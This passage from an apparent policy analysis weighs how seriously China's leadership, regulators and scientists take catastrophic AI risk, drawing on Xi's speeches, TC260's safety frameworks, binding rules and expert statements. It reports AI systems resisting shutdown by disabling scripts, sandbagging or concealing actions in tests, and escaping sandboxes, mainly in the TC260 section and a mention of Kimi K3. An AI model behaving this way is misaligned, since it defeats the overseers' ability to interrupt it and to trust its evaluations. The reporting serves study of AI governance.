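The origin of the wording gives some support to Singer's reading. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, found that Xi's language resembled documents that the safety association CnAISDA had circulated at the Paris AI summit two months earlier. If the resemblance is more than coincidence, people worried about advanced AI can get their phrases into a text approved at the highest level. That is stronger evidence of their access than of Xi sharing their worry.

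Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the same report's call to master chips as a response to a different fear. He thought the leadership probably saw "an existential threat from falling behind on AI development", made worse by American controls. In the race models' terms, this is fear of losing rather than fear of catastrophe.

The second session, on 30 January 2026, dealt with industries of the future, and the first public account mentioned risk only briefly. *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (CSIS, 2026), a Washington think tank's bilingual edition of that account, has Xi telling officials to "guard against related risks". The Central Committee's journal *Qiushi* did not publish the full speech until June, as CGTN (2026) had announced. In that text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi, 2026), or "Planning ahead for and developing future industries", Xi asks officials to prepare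 for 技术失控 ("technology going out of control"), ethical failures and the misuse of data.

Xi's use of the phrase "loss of control" is better evidence than anything Zhang or Ding said abroad, because he was speaking to the people who run China, not to foreigners. State media also left the phrase out of their first report, which they would have included if Xi had used it only to impress foreigners.

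The phrase is still thin evidence about AI. Party editors may revise speeches before *Qiushi* prints them, so they could have added the phrase between January and June. The industries Xi lists are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, "embodied intelligence" such as robots, and sixth-generation mobile networks, so the technology that goes out of control might be an engineered microbe rather than AI. The phrase is four characters long and appears in the last of five points, where the first instruction is to strengthen the party's central leadership. Xi also treats loss of control as less urgent than "chokepoint" problems, the party's term for dependence on technology that foreigners can cut off. Earlier in the speech, he calls for "extraordinary measures" to solve those problems.

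### Computing power in the Action Plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) is the longest of China's international proposals on AI. China released it on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Several of its 13 points relate to catastrophe or computing.

| Subject | Provisions in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Risk testing | Timely risk assessments; a system for testing and evaluating AI risks; management by category and tier |
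| Emergency response | Sharing of information about AI safety risks and threats; development of an emergency response to them |
| Misuse | Systems for tracing AI services |
| Foreign safety assessments | Platforms for mutual recognition between countries |
| Computing infrastructure | Faster construction of power supplies, networks, computing capacity and data centres around the world; a unified system of computing standards; help for developing countries to obtain and use AI |

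The ministry wants to spread computing power, with more data centres in more countries and fewer "technology barriers", and it proposes no limit on how much computing anyone may own or use. It mentions chips once, in a passage on energy, where it recommends low-power ones. The safety rules don't cover chips. The tracing provision covers AI services, and the testing provisions cover AI systems and their risks.

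A government could spread chips and still monitor them, and it might want location checks on the chips it exports to keep them with the intended buyers. The unified computing standards could later include a reporting requirement, and mutual recognition of safety assessments would give foreigners some role in judging Chinese AI. But the ministry suggests neither use, and it lists mutual recognition as one way to help developing countries build their capacity. If the world built data centres as quickly as the Action Plan proposes, inspectors would also have many more places to visit.

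The Action Plan is milder about catastrophe than the ministry's 2023 text. It calls for AI to be controllable but drops the statement that AI must always remain under human control, and it mentions misuse without naming terrorists. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference on the day the plan came out. He said that countries urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security, according to the Taipei Times, but he also described a shortage of computing power and chips as a bottleneck. He warned that monopolies and controls would make AI "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises".

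Chinese policy has kept to this line at home and abroad. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a State Council policy for 2025 to 2035, promotes AI in virtually every industry and aims to increase the supply of computing power. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. The plan's eight areas of work include better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

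### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he discussed innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance, in that order. On risk, he asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he said that as AI advances, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

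Directly after the sentence on human control, Xi said that countries should not stretch the idea of national security too far when dealing with AI, or put one country's security ahead of another's. Beijing has long complained about American export controls in similar words, and it could easily make the same complaint about a location check that Washington imposed on chips sold to China. Xi's principle would not rule out a reciprocal check on both countries' chips, since neither country's security would then come first. He called for closer coordination of governance rules and technical standards, and for a "consensus-based global governance framework", but did not mention verification.

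The Chinese and official English texts match closely, with a few differences of emphasis.

| Chinese text | Closer translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | gives equal weight to development and security | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | the more promptly measures against loss of control must be improved | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |
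| 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握 | the more precisely the degree of regulation must be judged | "make its oversight and governance precise and effective" |
| 泛化国家安全概念 | overextending the concept of national security | "overstretching the national security concept" |

The most important difference is that Xi told his Chinese audience that development and security carry equal weight, while readers of the English text learn only that China emphasises safety. The Chinese phrase about the degree of regulation also suggests that there can be too much of it, which the English "precise and effective" does not.

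The Chinese text is stronger than the English in one respect. Its second and third rows come from a sentence of the form "the faster AI develops, the more we must", which ties the need for precautions to the speed of development. The English text only describes AI as advancing at "a staggering speed". However, the Chinese word 失控 is less specialised than "loss of control" has become in English discussions of AI safety, as Chinese speakers also use it for a skidding car or a person who has lost their temper. And 安全 means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who promises 安全 may be thinking of accidents, hackers or foreign spies.

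The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the agreement commits WAICO to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. But the Action Plan had called the UN the "main channel", and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. WAICO cannot reassure Beijing about American compliance while the United States stays outside it.

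### The dispute over "control"

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, addressed the ambiguity in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech. She wrote that "controllability" has been a theme of Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But to her knowledge, Xi had never before spoken of 失控 (loss of control) as a risk specific to AI, and she thought he probably meant AI systems going wrong.

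She still doubted that the leadership was worried about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks may show concern about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the party's leading theoretical journal, published a day before the speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. A government with that worry might restrict how much officials, doctors and teachers rely on AI, but it would have no particular reason to limit the size of a training run.

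The April 2025 report of the Politburo session uses "controllable" (可控) in two senses. Xi wants AI to be 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable", and he wants the country's AI hardware and software to be 自主可控, which DigiChina's editors say means free of problematic foreign dependence or interference. A Huawei chip that needed a licence from an international council would be more controllable in the first sense but less so in the second, while an official reporting feature whose keys stayed in Beijing would satisfy both.

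Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the speech. She wrote that leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it in passing, but Xi had moved it forward, both in Shanghai and at a national science conference a few days earlier. She thinks Chinese policymakers regarded the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products, as a distant problem while China's models lagged. As those models approach the frontier, she argues, China also has a stronger incentive to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models.

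If Beijing's concern about loss of control grows as Chinese models catch up, as Lu's account suggests, it will be most worried when it also has a better chance of winning the AI race. That better chance would make restraint, including chip governance, less attractive.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, found it notable that Xi had recommitted himself to open-source AI. Open models can make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, which she called a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", although the danger of releasing them grows as they improve. She expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, and thought Beijing would put development and stability ahead of short-term gains. Open models fit poorly with a policy driven mainly by fear of catastrophe, because nobody can recall one after its release. Arcesati noted press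 reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some of them, but she could not tell whether the aim was safety or keeping Chinese know-how from leaking.

Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, attended the conference and reported a debate over whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from the factory to the end of their lives, so that authorities could monitor their safety in real time. A similar scheme for AI chips would involve attestation and location reporting under Chinese control. The debate suggests that people in Chinese policy circles have considered tracking hardware for safety.

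The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, is more hopeful. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026, updated in October) cites statements by Xi, Ding, Zhang, Li and others as evidence that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" since at least 2017. It also cites Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and a September 2026 warning by the standards committee TC260 about self-improving AI.

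The memo's best argument is that several officials in different posts have said similar things over three years, starting with an ambassador and later including the head of the party. A slogan invented for a single conference would probably have fallen out of use. The memo also claims only that China is willing to talk about governance, which a government can do without accepting foreign inspectors.

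The quotations selected in MIRI's memo make the signals look clearer than they are. MIRI quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but omits the next sentence, on overstretching national security. It quotes Zhang's remark about the wild horse without his attack on technological hegemony, and the 2023 Initiative without its objection to coercive measures. The memo also lists warnings by Chinese scientists beside those of the leadership, although open letters signed by scientists do not commit the Politburo to anything. The warnings still stand, but the omitted passages show that Beijing attaches conditions to cooperation, and those conditions concern the technology that chip governance would regulate.

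### How catastrophe ranks beside other aims

Growth comes first in nearly all of these texts. Ding said so directly, and Xi put innovation ahead of risk in his Shanghai speech. His pledges there reflect the same priority. He promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but attached no number, deadline or budget to preventing loss of control.

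Access to technology ranks nearly as high, because growth depends on it. The ministry objected to technological barriers in its 2023 and 2025 documents, and at home Xi demanded extraordinary measures to end dependence on foreign suppliers. Political control is harder to rank, because Chinese leaders seldom need to argue for it and, in speeches to foreigners, present it mostly as respect for sovereignty and for different social systems. Wagner and Zhou observed in 2025 that China's AI regulations dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, which suggests that the state acted on political risk before catastrophic risk.

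Catastrophe therefore probably ranks below all three, though higher than it did in 2023. The leaders present safety as a condition of fast development. Ding compared it to the brakes that let a driver accelerate, and Xi told his Shanghai audience that AI should be a "fine steed" that runs both fast and steadily. Neither man said what China would give up if speed and safety conflicted, or named a capability that its developers should not build. Leaders could have given all of these speeches whether they put *p* at 5% or 30%.

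Xi has asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. China can build all of these by itself, and features in Chinese chips that reported only to a Chinese regulator would suit them well. To accept foreign access to those chips, China would need a much greater fear of catastrophe than Xi has expressed, or some other reason.

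## What China's own AI safety rules require

Binding rules are stronger evidence of a government's concern than speeches are, but most of China's binding AI rules are not about catastrophe. Chinese regulators have dealt with loss of control mainly in guidance, which companies can legally ignore.

### Three versions of the safety framework

The fullest guidance comes from the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which has issued a new version every September since 2024. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to put the foreign ministry's 2023 Initiative into practice. Many of the risks it covered were familiar, such as biased answers and leaked data. But according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters also thought future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become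 self-aware and compete with people for control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described the text as China's first such framework and its treatment of frontier risks as substantial.

In the second version, released in September 2025, the drafters added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before it began to seek power. They also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website, cited by The Straits Times, explained that this principle concerned risks to human survival. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that the committee introduced principles for grading risks. The advice to companies also became more specific, with more than 30 measures according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework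 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. These include a way to restore an earlier version of a model during research and activity logs once a service is running.

The third version came out on 14 September 2026. The committee wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on Xinhua's website. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes some forms of loss of control as things that models have already done.

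| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself and compete with people for control | The same, possibly after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI has begun to improve itself; models have hidden abilities and refused shutdown |
| Advice to developers | General safety guidelines | More than 30 measures, arranged by stage | Guidelines by stage, and a separate framework for AI agents |
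| Legal force | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the 2026 text was guidance rather than compulsory law, but that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (interview carried by the local news site 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A developer that ignored the text would not break the law but might find the CAC harder to satisfy later.

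In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, representatives of two institutions that helped write the 2026 framework described how testing should work. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies outlined three layers, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technical support centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. This call from an official at the regulator's own technical centre suggests that such testing is incomplete, so outsiders should not assume that Chinese companies already carry it out.

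### Self-improvement, deception and refused shutdown

TC260 gives its broadest warning in the 2026 preface, where it writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI helps to build better AI. In the official English text, it adds that the possibility that the speed and direction of change might exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance".

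The committee is more concrete in its chapter on flaws in the models themselves. To finish a task, it writes, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safety measures, deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the passage lists three kinds of incident from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
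- Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- In pursuit of higher test scores, models escaped from isolated environments and broke into real systems outside.

The committee concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety evaluations. Elsewhere it warns that if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, decided to attack a computer network during a legitimate job, it could cause a large cybersecurity incident without any notice.

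The committee names no companies. In 2025, the American group Palisade Research published the best-known case of a disabled shutdown script, from tests of an OpenAI model, so the Chinese drafters may have relied partly on foreign evidence. They also had a Chinese example from August 2026, when Moonshot's model Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a British government test environment, as The Straits Times reports. The committee, an official Chinese body, has accepted that models can deceive and resist people, which removes one possible disagreement with American safety researchers.

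The framework's response to these dangers is cautious. Its principles make promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and respond to "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) with a plan to study guidelines on which everyone can agree. The framework grades risk by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Unlike Europe's AI Act, it does not consider how much computing went into training. The committee came closer to doing so in 2024, when it proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passed a threshold, though it gave no figure. Such a rule would give regulators a use for metering.

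In the 2026 text, TC260 treats chips as something to protect. It lists flaws and backdoors in chips that could let an attacker alter a model, steal its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), hijack a training run or interrupt the computation. The same passage covers countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips. A renewable operating licence is designed to interrupt computation if it lapses, so if foreigners held the keys, it would look to TC260 very much like the danger it describes. Attestation to a Chinese regulator would fit TC260's purposes better, because it could help reveal tampering with a chip or the software running on it.

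### What binds companies

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The law firm White & Case describes them as China's first specific regulation of such services. Before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Regulators can keep a product off the market at this stage.

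A 2024 technical standard tells companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Human testers try at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other groups are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard also asks companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for help with biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for those dangers, so a model could meet every numerical requirement without anyone checking whether it resists shutdown.

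In a short passage on hardware, the same standard tells companies to assess whether their supply of chips and computing power is secure, and recommends chips that verify their own software when they start up. Attestation relies partly on this kind of check. Chinese regulators have thus already encouraged a feature that chip governance would need, although they wanted it to protect the operator's system and did not call for the chip to report to anyone.

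The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a very capable system and use it internally, for example to speed up its own research, without registering it. Loss of control could begin at this stage, which is when a meter on the chips would be most informative.

In 2026, China introduced a security assessment for AI companions, meaning chatbots that people use as friends or partners. According to a legal blog at the University of Cologne, a provider needs the assessment when it first launches such a service, makes major technical changes, or passes one million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. It also has to remind users to take a break after two hours. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules require parental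 consent for children under 14 and ban virtual partners for all minors. Regulators imposed these costly obligations to prevent emotional dependence. The numerical thresholds are based on audience size, so a small companion app could need an assessment when a far more powerful model in a private laboratory does not.

China's rules for AI agents come closer to addressing loss of control. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. A government with no fear of extinction would probably want similar rules, since an agent that deletes files or spends money without permission causes problems for any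 business. The state's work on a safety benchmark for large models has similarly practical aims. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, addresses AI safety only in general terms. A new clause on AI calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but the law does not specify what developers must test or when they must stop. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* takes the clause as a sign of continued attention to AI safety. The clause also commits the state to support AI research and the construction of computing infrastructure, so the law treats more computing power as a national need.

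The national emergency plan is another sign that officials take AI accidents seriously. When the party and government revised it in February 2025, they added AI safety to a list of dangers that includes epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan organises the state's response to all kinds of disasters but does not limit what developers may build. Concordia AI also reported a standard for responding to AI emergencies. A government worried about catastrophe would make such preparations, but they would also help with a mass data leak or a chatbot that spread false rumours during a flood.

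### Company promises and voluntary thresholds

Chinese developers have made promises that go beyond the law. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments under a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, be more open about their models, and have testers attack the models to find weaknesses, which is known as red teaming. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) listed these commitments among the main developments of early 2025, along with plans to include frontier risks in technical standards. Zhipu, now Z.AI, had gone further in May 2024 by signing an international pledge in Seoul. Signatories agreed to define the levels of risk they consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels.

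Chinese AI companies publish little evidence that they test their models for safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

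These figures probably make the companies look worse than they are. The count starts three years before the 2024 commitments, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. Alibaba has also published a report on its red teaming and its efforts to align its models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. In autumn 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Still, a promise of openness is easy to check, and companies that publish results for so few models have not kept it very well.

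The most demanding Chinese thresholds come from researchers. Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring, while a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model enters the red zone, the developer should suspend its release, its development or both. A suspension would set a company back against its competitors, and no binding Chinese rule requires one on these grounds.

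The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models against the framework and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, strategic deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, and collusion between AI systems. No model entered the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models were also in it for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

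Those results are now old. Concordia AI runs a separate platform that monitors frontier models, and in May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It can use the platform to warn a developer but cannot make the developer stop. The thresholds in both projects depend on what a model can do, so evaluators can apply them without information from chips. Chip features would matter if an outside body had to confirm that a company had suspended training.

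### How strict China is with its strongest models

China arguably regulates frontier AI more than its reputation suggests. It makes public chatbots pass a government review before launch, and its guidance often turns into firmer rules. In September 2025, the CAC's framework made preventing loss of control a principle, and eight months later the agencies applied the idea to AI agents. According to Concordia AI, a major standards body has since published a 90-page report on agent safety that describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Chinese companies also have reason to follow official advice before it becomes law, because they depend on the same regulators for permission to launch. Counting only binding limits on model training would leave out much of this pressure.

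The evidence better supports the view that the requirements are still modest, at least for loss of control. Xiaomeng Lu's judgement that China imposes little on foundation models fits the rules in force. Concordia AI reports in *AI Safety in China #24* that a large state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control from artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same institution tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Regulators are unlikely to impose expensive limits to prevent loss of control if experts close to the state think it can wait.

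Companies do not behave as if they expect such limits either. In September 2026, TC260 called for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, but Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Both remarks appear in *Trump on superintelligence*, a November essay by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), which also describes a new article in the party journal *Qiushi*. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This warning is more direct than Xi's in Shanghai, but the article did not call for slower development.

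China's burdensome AI rules are weak evidence that its government fears catastrophe, because a government that cared only about political content, fraud and children's welfare would have reason to adopt nearly all of them. The passages on deception and self-improvement would be harder to explain without such fear, but they don't oblige anyone to act. They are some evidence that officials are worried, but they don't show that officials would accept a loss for the sake of safety. Under the registration system, an agency already examines AI products and can block their launch, so China could add reports from domestic chips to that process without creating a new regulator or giving foreigners access.

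In November 2026, Chinese officials said they were preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, and legislation covering data, computing power and algorithms, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). They gave no timetable. If the law only promotes the supply of computing power, as the Cybersecurity Law does, it will be evidence of industrial policy. If it requires developers to report or limit their largest training runs, including those for models they never release, it will be the first binding Chinese rule that is hard to explain by concern over content.

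## What Chinese experts and safety institutes believe

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have said publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, a far blunter warning than any Xi has given. They do not make policy, but Beijing has more reason to trust their estimates of the danger than Washington's.

### A safety institute without its own staff

Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The fullest account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study that draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. It describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing bodies, with Tsinghua University in Beijing at its centre. The other founders include Peking University, the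 Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID.

The British institute began as a new government organisation with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and both it and the American institute test companies' models for dangerous abilities. CnAISDA, by contrast, appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own when Singer and colleagues wrote. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its main job was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advised the government. Because it was a coalition, Beijing did not have to choose between the rival groups that had hoped to become the national institute. It put no new obligations on Chinese developers.

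Singer and colleagues believe that the experts behind CnAISDA sincerely fear catastrophe, but that the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions of AI. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) pointed out when CnAISDA launched that other countries had left China out when they formed their network of safety institutes. A government with no fear of AI would still have wanted to take part, so China's support for CnAISDA is weak evidence that it fears AI. The institute's name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

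The proposals that CnAISDA circulated in Paris were ambitious for an organization with its resources. It proposed thresholds to give early warning of AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, and cooperation against terrorists' use of AI. It also wanted the international community to know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or running. The Chinese version is slightly firmer and refers to having the "means" (手段) to do so. Chip features might be one such means, since models run on chips, but CnAISDA doesn't explain in any of its six proposals how anyone would stop a dangerous model.

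Singer and colleagues are cautious about CnAISDA's influence. They thought Xi's April 2025 warning to the Politburo suggested that the group might be affecting the leadership's thinking, and they named that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test. The group did fairly well there. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), CnAISDA organised the conference's first main session explicitly about AI safety. Huo Fupeng, an official at the state's economic planning agency, told the audience that the founders had acted "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before. The head of CAICT warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

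*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers later in 2025 by the same three Carnegie researchers, was not much more positive. CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget, and in the researchers' view it had done little of substance about global risks. They added that domestic work, such as testing models, would be stronger evidence that the leadership was concerned.

By July 2026 its public activity was still mostly discussion. It held a closed-door evening meeting at that year's Shanghai conference for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists the subjects as risk assessment, safety standards and their recognition across borders. The speakers presented evaluation work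 by Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the technical work was still coming from its members.

Other Chinese bodies do more of the testing that Britain's institute does. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which serves the city government, appears to evaluate Chinese models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the risk framework with green, yellow and red zones. CAICT invites companies to register for safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the first round for 2026. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations tested for outputs ranging from content that embarrasses the state to advice on making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of the evaluations was sometimes unclear.

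### Five experts and what they have said

Andrew Yao, the most eminent of the scientists who have spoken out, is the only winner in China of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and heads Tsinghua's College of AI. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. He was calmer at CnAISDA's meeting in July 2026, where he divided the risks into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". Cognitive erosion seems close to the worry about preserving human judgement that appeared in a party journal the same month. Yao made the 2024 and 2026 remarks in Shanghai, so he was not warning only audiences abroad.

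Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing safety institute and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. According to MIRI, he added that nobody had yet given superintelligence "any practical reasons" to protect people, and that doing so might take decades. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, one of the few people close to Chinese policy to have made such a call. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

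Xue Lan has the closest ties to government. He is a dean at Tsinghua and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In a May 2024 article in *Science*, he, Yao and other researchers warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. On the panel with Sanders, Xue called existing international agreements on AI "fragmented and not as effective as they should be", according to MIRI. People who want verification make the same complaint, but Xue did not propose verification.

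Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In April 2026 he and Yao signed a declaration in London on AI-enabled attacks, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports. The signatories expected that within a year, terrorists and criminals with very little capacity would gain some state-level hacking abilities. The joint declaration is weaker evidence of Zhang's own opinion than a speech would be, but he helped start the series of meetings that produced it.

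Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, approaches AI through diplomacy. In April 2025 Xiao argued that the United States and China should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". Of the five, Xiao links catastrophe most directly to relations with Washington. But Xiao puts trust first, whereas supporters of chip governance hope that verification can work without much trust.

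Four of the five work at Tsinghua, and all have unusually close ties to foreign researchers. They may have picked up some of their views abroad, and foreigners who meet them repeatedly could easily overestimate how common those views are in China.

### Doubts about the danger and about American motives

Other Chinese experts accept the danger in principle but think dealing with it can wait. One state-affiliated think tank, for example, ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority. An official who shared that view might agree with everything Yao says and still see no reason to make concessions now.

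Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has acted as CnAISDA's main public voice, disagrees with some Western scientists about which systems are dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian Turing Award winner, has warned that releasing ever more powerful models could end in catastrophe. In a February 2025 newspaper article responding to him, Fu supported cooperation against catastrophic risks but defended open-source models, an area where Chinese companies are strong. She conceded that these models are easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find faults. In her view, a rule that confined the strongest models to approved chips might make AI less safe.

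A stronger suspicion is that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua, writes that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy", protecting chosen American companies and making export controls look respectable. Dong cites Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company at first gave only to selected institutions, and argues that access followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

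In the same article, Dong still calls the cyber, biological and chemical risks genuine and proposes borrowing the Cold War principle of "trust, but verify". Independent testers would check a model's most worrying abilities before release, and afterwards the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography would let an outsider confirm these facts without seeing the model's weights or data. Dong wants the checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, and expects states to try to evade them.

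This is a Chinese argument for outside verification, the third level of acceptance, from someone who distrusts American motives. Dong objects to standards that American institutions write for American products, so a location check specified in Washington would meet the same objection. A design that both countries had worked on might avoid it and be acceptable in Beijing.

### What the scientists' dialogues ask for

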